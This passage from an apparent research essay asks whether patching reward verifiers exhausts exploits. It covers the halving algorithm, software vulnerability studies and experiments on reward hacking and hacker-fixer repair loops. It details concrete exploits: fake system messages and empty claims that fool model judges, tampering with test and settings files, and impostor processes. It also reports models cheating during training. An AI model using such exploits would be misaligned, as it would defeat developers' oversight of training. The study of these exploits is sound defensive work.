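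One condition is that the true objective is on the list. Otherwise, the algorithm can discard every candidate. Another version keeps all N candidates but gives each a weight of 1 and, whenever the weighted majority is wrong, halves the weight of those that voted wrongly. Each mistake then removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best candidate is wrong k times, its weight is still at least 1/2ᵏ, so the total number of mistakes M is at most about 2.41 × (k + log₂ N). With 1,024 candidates and a best candidate that is wrong five times, the limit is 36. But if even the best candidate is wrong about a steady share of the outputs, k and the limit keep growing.

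The designers must also notice every mistake and label it correctly. An exploit that nobody notices rules out no candidate objectives, so the policy can keep using it. A wrong label is worse, because it permanently discards the true objective. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training raised human approval while correctness barely changed, which suggests that labels can become less reliable as the policy gets better at winning approval.

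Finally, the limit is useful only if the list of candidates is reasonably short. Picking out one candidate takes log₂ N binary digits, so an objective that takes a million digits to specify has a limit of a million mistakes. For a reward model with a billion parameters of 16 binary digits each, the limit is 16 billion, which is too high to be useful in practice. Reward models learn from far fewer examples than that, but the halving argument doesn't explain why, and it can't be used to predict how many patches a real reward will need. It also doesn't limit the time between mistakes, so the tenth may come long after the ninth.

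### When each mistake is affordable

Ten mistakes are too many if one of them could be a catastrophe, so the argument belongs with the idea of low-stakes alignment. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Let ρ be the largest loss from one bad decision, and let k now be the number of decisions the system makes before a correction takes effect. Under the halving algorithm, a mistake can happen up to k times before the designers discard the candidates responsible for it, so the total loss is at most ρ × k × log₂ N. With 1,024 candidates, a maximum loss of 1 per decision and a delay of 50 decisions, the total can't exceed 500, however long the system runs.

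Research on low-stakes alignment uses a similar target for systems that developers keep retraining. After T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T. Ignoring a constant factor, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the allowed loss is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, which is 10% of the worst case. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 1% of the worst case. Mathematicians can prove such limits for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the lowest loss. Neural networks don't have this property, so the case for expecting the same result from them is informal. The target also assumes that the designers can score each decision correctly.

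Most exploits in training are low-stakes because developers can discard the run, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that even a test can harm an outside company. Small steps can also add up to a large change if people can't understand them well enough to object.

### Do software vulnerabilities run out?

Security engineers have long asked whether finding and fixing flaws reduces the number left to find, and early studies disagreed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla reasoned that if a program starts with N vulnerabilities and people find each remaining one at a constant rate b, then the rate of discovery should decline over time t as N × b × e^(−bt). He looked for this decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0, using a public vulnerability database. Neither linear nor exponential fits showed a significant trend for any of them, and he could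 not rule out a constant rate of discovery. But with only 39 to 111 vulnerabilities per program, his tests could easily have missed a slow decline.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions, tracing each vulnerability through the source code to the version that introduced it. Reports of vulnerabilities present from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that 67.6% of these original vulnerabilities had been found by the end. Progress was slow, since finding half of them took at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years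 of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

These studies count reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure the searchers' effort or skill. In 2026, AI-assisted searching sharply increased the number of security bugs found in Firefox. According to figures reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 of these bugs each month in 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

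Much of the April jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which found 271 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes. Techzine's *Mozilla* reports that some of the bugs had been in the code for more than 15 or even 20 years, and that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Mozilla partly credited better methods of directing the models, so the increase doesn't measure the models' ability alone. Still, the steady monthly counts of 2025 clearly reflected how people were searching more than how many bugs were left. A quiet period after patching a training environment could be misleading for the same reason.

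Mozilla nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite". It argues that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the new bugs. Firefox is built from modules so that people can reason about it, which should limit how obscure its bugs can be. If machines can cheaply find everything that an expert could find, attackers lose the advantage of needing only one bug that defenders have missed. Mozilla adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

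The count of newly found Firefox vulnerabilities had not reached zero by November 2026. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model found another 81 previously unknown ones (*GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, EconoTimes, 2026). Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 flaws found with the help of OpenAI's tools (*Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, TecStudio, 2026). Nobody has published how much searching produced these numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the number of remaining bugs is shrinking. But a second model could still find bugs months after the first had found hundreds.

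The repairs also take a lot of work. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, and that Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June.

Some differences between reward exploits and software vulnerabilities favour patching. An attacker needs only one working vulnerability, whereas a reward exploit does no harm in training if it earns less reward than doing the task as intended. Browser makers had already accepted a similar standard. Mozilla says it used to aim to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Training also makes a policy use a high-reward exploit more often, which gives reviewers more chances to see it, while a browser vulnerability can go unused for decades. Developers can also count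 a policy's attempts exactly, so they can measure discoveries against search effort in a way that Ozment and Schechter could not.

Reward exploits can also be harder to detect than software bugs. According to Techzine, Mozilla's system runs test cases on special versions of Firefox, where a crash is strong evidence of a memory error. A policy that flatters a model judge causes no crash, and the judge may record the attempt as a success. The evidence from software therefore applies best to verifiers that are ordinary programs, and least well to human raters and model judges.

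### New environments and rejected honest work

Even if one environment has a finite number of exploits, developers keep adding environments. Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and 53 of them came from code added after their study began. New exploits should enter training in the same way, and probably faster, because developers introduce whole new sets of tasks.

Suppose each round of development adds 100 new exploits and patching then removes half of the open ones. The number left after patching settles at 100. If patching removes 80%, it settles at 25. In general, if each round adds *a* exploits and patching removes a fraction *f* of the open ones, the number left settles at *a*(1 − *f*)/*f*. Better patching lowers this level but can't bring it to zero unless it removes every open exploit or development stops adding new ones.

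Repairing the process that produces environments can reduce the number of exploits that new environments add. *CUA-Gym*, for example, scans every new checker for a known flaw, so developers don't have to find that flaw again in each task. The scan only catches flaws they already know about. Developers may also need more environments than they can build carefully.

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests a way around that problem. Developers would first train a model in many cheap, flawed environments and accept that it learns to cheat. They would then train a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the first model, using only its cheat-free attempts in a smaller set of robust environments. Imitation needs far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, so developers could check each one more thoroughly. According to the list, the fresh copy might still pick up some of the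 first model's tendency to cheat, even from clean examples.

The other objection is that restrictions can block honest work. In the worked example, honest programming earns 0.70 and exploit D earns 0.55. Suppose the designers close another exploit with a strict rule against code that resembles it, and the rule wrongly rejects a quarter of the honest programs that used to pass. Honest work then earns 0.525, so D becomes the best choice if the rule doesn't affect it.

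Patching doesn't have to reduce task success, which stayed almost unchanged in the tightened environment in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Removing access to the grader's files, for instance, rarely interferes with an honest solution. Rules that judge an attempt by its appearance are riskier, because each added rule could reject an honest solution.

Designers may not notice the damage, because an honest program that a rule wrongly rejects looks like an ordinary failure. The halving algorithm counts these rejections as mistakes too and learns from them, but only if someone supplies the correct verdict. Designers who review only the successful attempts for cheating will never supply it. They would also need to review a sample of the failures, or test the verifier after each patch on solutions they know are correct.

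## Which exploit a policy finds after one is closed

A verifier may still have dozens of flaws after a patch, but training can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces from time to time. A patch can therefore displace optimization only if another profitable exploit is within the policy's reach, and exploits are exhausted when none is. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests this most directly. It predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first, then simulated patches and predicted again.

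### Exposure

The researchers trained the policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using GRPO. For each problem, GRPO compared eight attempts and made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The only reward was the verdict of a language model acting as judge, and the researchers used seven different judges.

Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content. The researchers tracked 14 such patterns, including a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The policy almost never produced these patterns, so before reinforcement learning the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares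 rotated between three versions of the policy, so a pattern that the judges accepted could be rare in one version and common in another.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded uses per training step: the 256 answers in each step, times how often the policy produces the pattern, times how often the judge accepts it. In one run, the policy made the "advanced algorithms" claim in 2.16% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61, or about 3.4. The judge accepted an unsupported claim of proof 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.39% of answers, for an exposure of 0.9. The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first.

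The main experiment had 36 runs, 33 with planted patterns and three without. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. Exposure, calculated before training, correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six and the policy's frequency alone in two. Exposure also predicted timing, since a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as many steps to take off.

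This is strong evidence, but only for one small policy over 300 steps, on problems with whole-number answers. The researchers also had a list of every pattern they were looking for. A larger policy might produce exploits that nobody has listed, and those can't be ranked by exposure.

### Closing one pattern

To simulate a patch, the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern and left every other answer to the judge. They chose runs in which exposure and acceptance rate predicted different patterns under the rule, and recorded the predictions beforehand.

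In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but this did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. A designer who tested only the judge would have ranked the blocked flaw as the most urgent one to fix.

In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Those delays could be chance, because the researchers checked for exploitation only every ten steps and repeated runs of the same training recipe vary a lot. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained a coding model ten times on each of eight recipes and recorded when half of its attempts had become hacks. The median for five runs of a recipe differed from the median for the other five by 23.5% on average, which would be about 14 steps for an exploit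 that takes off at step 60.

Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in one of these two runs. In the other, it ranked text posing as a system message first, but the policy moved to the "advanced algorithms" claim, which ranked third. The judge accepted the fake system message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the policy's initial answers. GRPO only strengthens answers that score above the average, so the fake message had a margin of about four percentage points, compared with about 35 for the "advanced algorithms" claim. The researchers also tried a score that accounts for this average, but in this run it favoured yet another pattern. Their three correct predictions in four patched runs therefore include only one correct prediction of where exploitation would move.

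These runs had the rule in place from the first step, whereas developers often patch after a policy has started cheating. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, patched the test program for a 14-billion-parameter coding model partway through training, when about 40% of the model's attempts were hacks. The test program had three flaws. A submission could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit early, or alter a settings file that the testing software loads. The researchers then trained copies of the model with two of the flaws closed, leaving a different one open for each copy. After 60 steps, the copies were using the remaining flaw in 49% to 61% of their attempts.

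Another copy of the policy received a reward based on a complete set of tests, and its hack rate fell to 3%. When the flawed reward returned after 80 steps, the hack rate climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The accurate reward had removed the incentive to hack, but the policy could still resume hacking quickly.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also reports six runs with two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six. Three of these runs show what happened afterwards.

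| Run | Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Takes off at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | 50 |
| 1 | Unsupported claim of proof | 0.39% | 90% | 0.89 | 70 |
| 2 | Single opening brace | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |
| 3 | Unsupported claim of proof | 1.59% | 90% | 3.66 | 50 |
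| 3 | Fake system message | 2.02% | 30% | 1.55 | Never |

In run 2, the judge accepted about 22% of the policy's answers at first. As the policy switched to the brace, the average acceptance rate rose towards the brace's 69%. The policy still occasionally produced "Thought process:", which could beat that average because the judge accepted it 86% of the time, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace. In run 3, the fake system message could not beat the average, which was already moving towards 90%.

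In six runs across the study, a second pattern became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Five of those runs had no patch, so a new exploit can appear soon after a patch without the patch having caused it. A higher acceptance rate isn't enough for a pattern to spread, though. In another run with the same pair of patterns as run 1, the policy had stopped producing the unsupported claim of proof by the time that claim would have earned more reward, and it kept making the "advanced algorithms" claim.

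### Exploits that stayed out of reach

Before the researchers planted anything, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded uses per step, and no pattern in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92. As this gap would suggest, the three main runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

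A robust judge had the same effect. The policy never exploited xVerify, the most robust of the seven judges, although it had the same planted habits as in the runs with other judges. xVerify accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, so a pattern that made up 4% of the policy's answers would have had an exposure of at most 0.04.

But 300 steps is a short run. If the relation between exposure and timing held at much lower exposures, a pattern with an exposure of 0.03 would take off after roughly 11,000 steps. No experiment has tested the relation that far outside its range, but the estimate shows why a pattern that doesn't take off in a short run might still do so in a longer one.

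Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a policy can learn rare exploits, even if it learns them slowly. The company, which develops AI training tools, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. "Forgotten" initially appeared in 7.81% of stories and reached half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" initially appeared in 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" initially appeared in 0.16%, and after 100 steps it was in 47.7% and still rising.

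With a batch size of 128, "Tuesday" initially earned a reward about once every five steps, far below the lowest exposure at which the mathematics policy exploited anything. One likely reason it still spread is that Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, so each reward changed the model more. The exposure an exploit needs to spread therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the exploit.

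Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 325 coding runs. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. The learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing. Putting easy problems first made hacking worse, while a better order of the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant. Developers can therefore delay an exploit without patching it, which gives them more time to find it.

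### Why difficult tasks invite exploits

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no pattern became common, even with an exposure of 9.4.

The explanation is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)), which determines how strongly training reinforces it. This advantage is about 2.5 when only one answer passes and about 0.5 when six pass. On average, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

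Difficulty has an effect on finished models similar to the one Roth and colleagues found with puzzle games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes standard and hard versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of attempts, respectively, on the hard ones. Honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

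Prime Intellect found that a model can also learn exploits quickly on very easy tasks. In a second experiment, it rewarded the model for following writing rules and added a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the outputs by step 38 when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, by step 47 when they were trivial, and by step 77 when they were of intermediate difficulty. The result for trivial rules seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, but the two rewards worked differently. The "silver" bonus came on top of the reward for following the rules, so even a perfect response could earn more by using the word. A correct mathematics answer that passed the judge already had the full reward, so an exploit could add nothing.

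Prime Intellect also tried something close to a patch by adding a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The model adopted "silver" faster, because the rule made the honest task harder while the secret bonus remained.

### How earlier training changes what is in reach

A small amount of cheating in a policy's earlier training can be enough to change the habits it starts with. In *Countdown-Code*, a model could earn reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the puzzle's files. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They kept every solution that passed the tests, including the roughly 190 (about 1.2%) that had passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter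 model cheated in more than 96% of its attempts, but Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same examples, hardly cheated.

The examples may also have determined which exploit the models used. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test file, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the puzzle's target number. Both exploits passed the tests, so a difference in reward doesn't explain which one each model used. The models also differed in size, so the examples may not be the only reason.

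EleutherAI had more trouble getting models to use exploits. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly in reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects this is related to a result from its fine-tuning tests, in which Qwen 3 32B could find unfamiliar exploits when asked but seldom used them unprompted.

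GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits much more readily, so closing the 13 types it had trained on would leave many others available to it. In a follow-up, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, the same model eventually used every exploit type held out of its training, generally starting with the simpler ones. Many of the first exploits looked accidental. The share of successful exploits whose reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" was 62.5% of 56 at one early checkpoint and 16.7% of 192 at a later one. A policy can therefore find its next exploit by accident while trying to do the task.

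Simply giving a model information about exploits seems to have a narrower effect. EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking. This version exploited the coding problems roughly three times as often as the original, but favoured the same three types of exploit in the same order. It did not regularly use the more complicated exploits in the documents. During reinforcement learning, it came to cheat almost constantly within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed those three types, but not when few did.

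### The cheapest exploit or the most familiar one

Early in training, a policy whose exploit has been closed moves to the exploit that it most often produces and the verifier most often accepts, as long as that exploit scores higher than the policy's average answer. This describes displacement better than the usual account, in which the policy moves to the exploit that earns the most reward for the least effort. In one run, the policy passed over the single brace, which takes as little effort as any answer can and which the judge often accepted. The researchers had included it in only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, and the policy exploited a more familiar pattern first.

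The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument covers which options score well under the reward, but not how often a policy tries them. In the worked example, closing exploit A leaves B, which passes 95% of the time, and C, which passes 80%. Suppose the policy tries B once in 10,000 attempts and C once in 100. In a step with 256 attempts, C earns about two rewards on average and B about 0.02. B has a larger advantage over honest work, which earns 0.70, but the policy tries C 100 times as often, so C gets about 40 times as much reinforcement and the policy moves to C.

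If the designers then close C, the run may end before the policy comes to rely on B, and patching will appear to have removed every exploit. With more steps or a higher learning rate, the policy could still adopt B, since B earns more reward than doing the task as intended. The size of an exploit's reward therefore matters more the longer training continues, provided the policy keeps trying the exploit.

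Designers can use exposure to decide which known flaw to close first, but only if they measure it on the policy they are about to train. They also need a way to find flaws missing from their list, such as a separate agent that searches for exploits.

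## Repairing verifier code over many rounds

An agent instructed to look for exploits can give a better idea of how many a verifier contains than a policy in training, which comes across them by chance. If a second agent repairs each flaw and the first then attacks the repaired verifier, many rounds should show whether the exploits run out. Two overlapping groups of researchers tried this in 2026 on verifiers that are ordinary programs.

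### How many exploits one task can have

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by auditing 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They asked three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. The models could read the instructions but not the verifier. A language model then judged which passing attempts had cheated, and 323 tasks (16%) had at least one confirmed exploit. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives.

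Many of the tasks had several exploits. In one task, the agent must set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages under the right names, by running a dummy process in place of the display, and by replacing the program that reports the sizes. A patch that checks whether the reporting program is genuine would leave the other two exploits open.

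The share of hackable tasks is less certain. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, although they describe the same three models and 3,632 cheating attempts. In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, they count 47 of the 89 tasks as hackable, while Zhong and colleagues counted 13.

The totals differ because some benchmarks share tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the audit's dataset, lists overlaps of 88 and 20 tasks, and subtracting these from 1,968 leaves 1,860. None of the three papers explains why the counts of hackable tasks differ (*Terminal Wrench* has 331). Zhong's and Zeng's groups both count 238 in SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, so their counts differ only in the other four.

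### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues repaired verifiers with three language-model agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver. Each round goes as follows.

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and on the later ones it can read summaries of the earlier failures.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier so that the attack no longer works.
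3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited copy. If it passes, the edit takes effect. If it fails, the fixer gets a record of the failure and tries again in the next round.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired verifier.

The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, and the researchers then label the task robust. Otherwise it ends after ten rounds. The label is a practical stand-in for having no exploits left, but it means only that one hacker failed in three attempts.

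The researchers wanted a cheap model's repairs to hold against better models, so they gave the hacker an advantage by letting it read the verifier's code. In one task that scores how much faster a program runs than a reference program, the hacker found that it could raise its score by slowing down the reference, and it carried out this attack twice. A model that could not read the code did not find the attack in 49 attempts.

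### One verifier shared by a hundred tasks

KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors, and the tasks in its first level all use the same verifier. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 of these tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The fixers shared repairs that applied to every task. By the end, the verifier for the matrix multiplication task contained defences that fixers had written for 13 other tasks, but none written for matrix multiplication itself.

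The researchers then tested that verifier with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made 133 attempts to carry out 15 published exploits, 49 attempts to cheat without hints, and 49 honest attempts.

| Verifier | Published exploits succeed | Unaided attacks succeed | Honest solutions pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
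| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The relaxed versions exist because the loop made the verifiers reject honest solutions. To save time, the researchers used a fixed reference solution as the solver on KernelBench. This solution didn't use the standard method of submitting custom code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits. After the loop, the researchers showed the fixer a rejected honest solution, and it relaxed two of the defences. The researchers applied the same change to the verifiers from earlier rounds.

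At round 5, the unrelaxed verifier stopped nearly every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution. Once relaxed, it let 61% of the unaided attacks through, not far below the original 76%. The attack success rate (the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward) should therefore be reported with the share of honest solutions that pass. By round 8, relaxing the verifier no longer let any attack through, so the other defences were enough to stop them.

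The run that reached zero never met its stopping rule. After 14 rounds, the hacker was still finding new exploits that worked when it could read the verifier's code. In another version of the loop, the hacker could not read the verifier and the fixers did not share repairs. That loop labelled the task robust after two rounds, but its hacker may just have been too weak to find the remaining exploits. Published exploits still worked 52% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its unaided attacks, the same rate as before any repair.

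### A different verifier for each task

Terminal Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with its own tests. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of these tasks, this time with a language model as the solver. Unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% after. The share of tasks in which at least one of three attacks succeeded fell from 56% to 30%.

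The repairs were less effective against eight published exploits, all devised by people, that tamper with software the verifier relies on. These exploits succeeded 50% of the time before the repairs and 39% after. The most effective one still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 87%.

When the hacker could not read the verifier, the repair loop raised the success rate of published exploits confirmed by a judge from 43% to 51%. When the hacker could read it, the rate fell to 35%. Zhong and colleagues think the hacker who couldn't read the verifier never tried attacks of this kind, so the fixers left them open while adding code that the exploits could use. The rule changes in Eurisko's wargame had a similar effect.

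### Moving the verifier out of reach

In those experiments, the verifier ran in the same workspace as the agent, so an agent could leave behind altered tools that the verifier would then use. Zeng and colleagues begin by giving the verifier a clean workspace. They run a reference solution to see which files the task should produce, and copy only those files into the new workspace. The first list is broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

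The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, and the hacker can read the verifier throughout. Each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task, the verifier must accept every honest solution already on file, and a new solver must succeed from the original instructions. A task counts as robust only if three attacks fail, the fixer has made at least one accepted repair, and no earlier attack on the current version earned full reward.

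They used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then tested the results with stronger models. These are the rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| Verifier | Unaided attacks | Attacks with published hints | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated, no repairs | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
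| Round 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation accounted for most of the fall in unaided attacks and nearly all of the fall in attacks with published hints. It made little difference to an attacker that could read the verifier, because the files that cross into the clean workspace can still exploit weak tests. The repairs reduced those attacks by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by about one point per round after that.

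The success rate of unaided attacks hardly changed after round 5. If exploits were running out everywhere, it should have kept falling towards zero. But the loop for each task ends once Luna finds nothing, so later rounds cover fewer and fewer tasks. The levelling off therefore partly reflects Luna's limits as a hacker, and doesn't show that the remaining flaws are impossible to repair.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with a single repair, in which the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and responded to them all at once. With the same checks on repairs, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of unaided attacks and 83.3% of attacks where it could read the code. Without the checks, these rates fell to 18.6% and 72.5%, but only 83.0% of honest solutions passed. The loop did better on all of these measures, except that the single repair with checks accepted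 slightly more honest solutions (93.8%). The comparison is not quite fair, because the single repair cost about $25 in model fees and the loop about $153.

One SETA task shows why it helps to attack again after each repair. The agent has to fix a program that shuts down its worker processes, including one that ignores requests to stop. The hacker first faked the log entries that the verifier checked. When the fixer made the verifier watch the real processes, the hacker's program rewrote the worker that ignored stop requests so that it obeyed them. After the second repair it used impostor processes, and after the third it generated replacement workers. The fourth repair stopped the submitted program from modifying the original workers. The hacker's next three attacks failed. Three by Opus 5 also failed, though it had succeeded in all three attempts before separation and in all three after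 it.

In this task, patching displaced optimization to new exploits three times before the exploits ran out, at least for these attackers. The last repair removed a permission, which fits the argument that one structural repair can close many exploits.

### Why KernelBench reached zero and Terminal Bench did not

Defenders' work is much more effective when tasks share a verifier. In each round on KernelBench, hackers on up to 100 tasks attacked largely the same code, and a repair for one task could protect all the others. On Terminal Bench, only one hacker attacked each task's tests, and the fixers could share only repairs to the common start-up code.

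The common exploits in command-line tasks are also hard to fix with a single change. Bercovich and colleagues describe them as specific to each task, not to the system that runs the tests. The largest category, found in 2,243 of the 3,632 cheating attempts, is programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Better tests would catch these programs, but someone has to write them separately for each task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* likewise traced the success of repeated patching to the original design.

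Patching a verifier can't close an exploit if the verifier can't observe how the exploit differs from a correct solution. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the test environment, an overwritten file and an ordinary deleted file look the same, so no change to the tests can catch an agent that only deletes the file.

The published exploits for the two benchmarks differed as well. Many of those for KernelBench had been used by AI models, and the loop's hacker could find similar ones. The eight for Terminal Bench came from people and involved steps the hacker rarely came up with. Separating the verifier stopped most of these eight. In the October study, it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with these hints from 23.2% to 3.3% before any repairs. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the later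 one gave the attacker all eight hints at once and used a different set of tasks. Still, Opus 5 succeeded with hints 82% of the time after the loop ran without separation, which suggests that the design of the workspace mattered more for these exploits than the number of rounds.

The zero on KernelBench also depends on what the attacker can see. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks and isolated the timing as well as the tests. Without the verifier's code, two of three strong models never succeeded in an attack, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts. With the code, the three models succeeded 44%, 63% and 81% of the time. Exploits therefore remained after the hardening, but models that couldn't read the verifier rarely found them. The verifier can't avoid contact with the attacker's code, because it has to run that code to measure its speed.

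### Weaker defenders and stronger attackers

In the worked example, a more capable policy undid the patching, but the loops suggest that a weaker model's repairs can withstand attacks by a somewhat stronger one. On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash's repairs stopped every recorded attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, Luna's repairs reduced unaided attacks by OpenAI's own stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, from 43.5% to 7.8%.

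The defender appears to need more information than the attacker. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with a hacker that couldn't read the verifier, Opus 5 succeeded in 25.8% of its unaided attacks instead of 12.1%. The defender loses its advantage if the attacker has the same information. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks when given the verifier's code, which shows how much the weaker defender had missed. The experiments also cover only the gap between today's models, while an environment may stay in use through several generations of models.

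Automated repair does answer one part of the case for displacement, that people close exploits at human speed. Hardening cost about $1.45 per task in model fees on Terminal Bench, so developers could afford to repeat it whenever they have a better hacker. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hacker from the same generation as the policy in training should tend to find the same exploits as the policy, but they did not test this.

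### What repairs cost honest solutions

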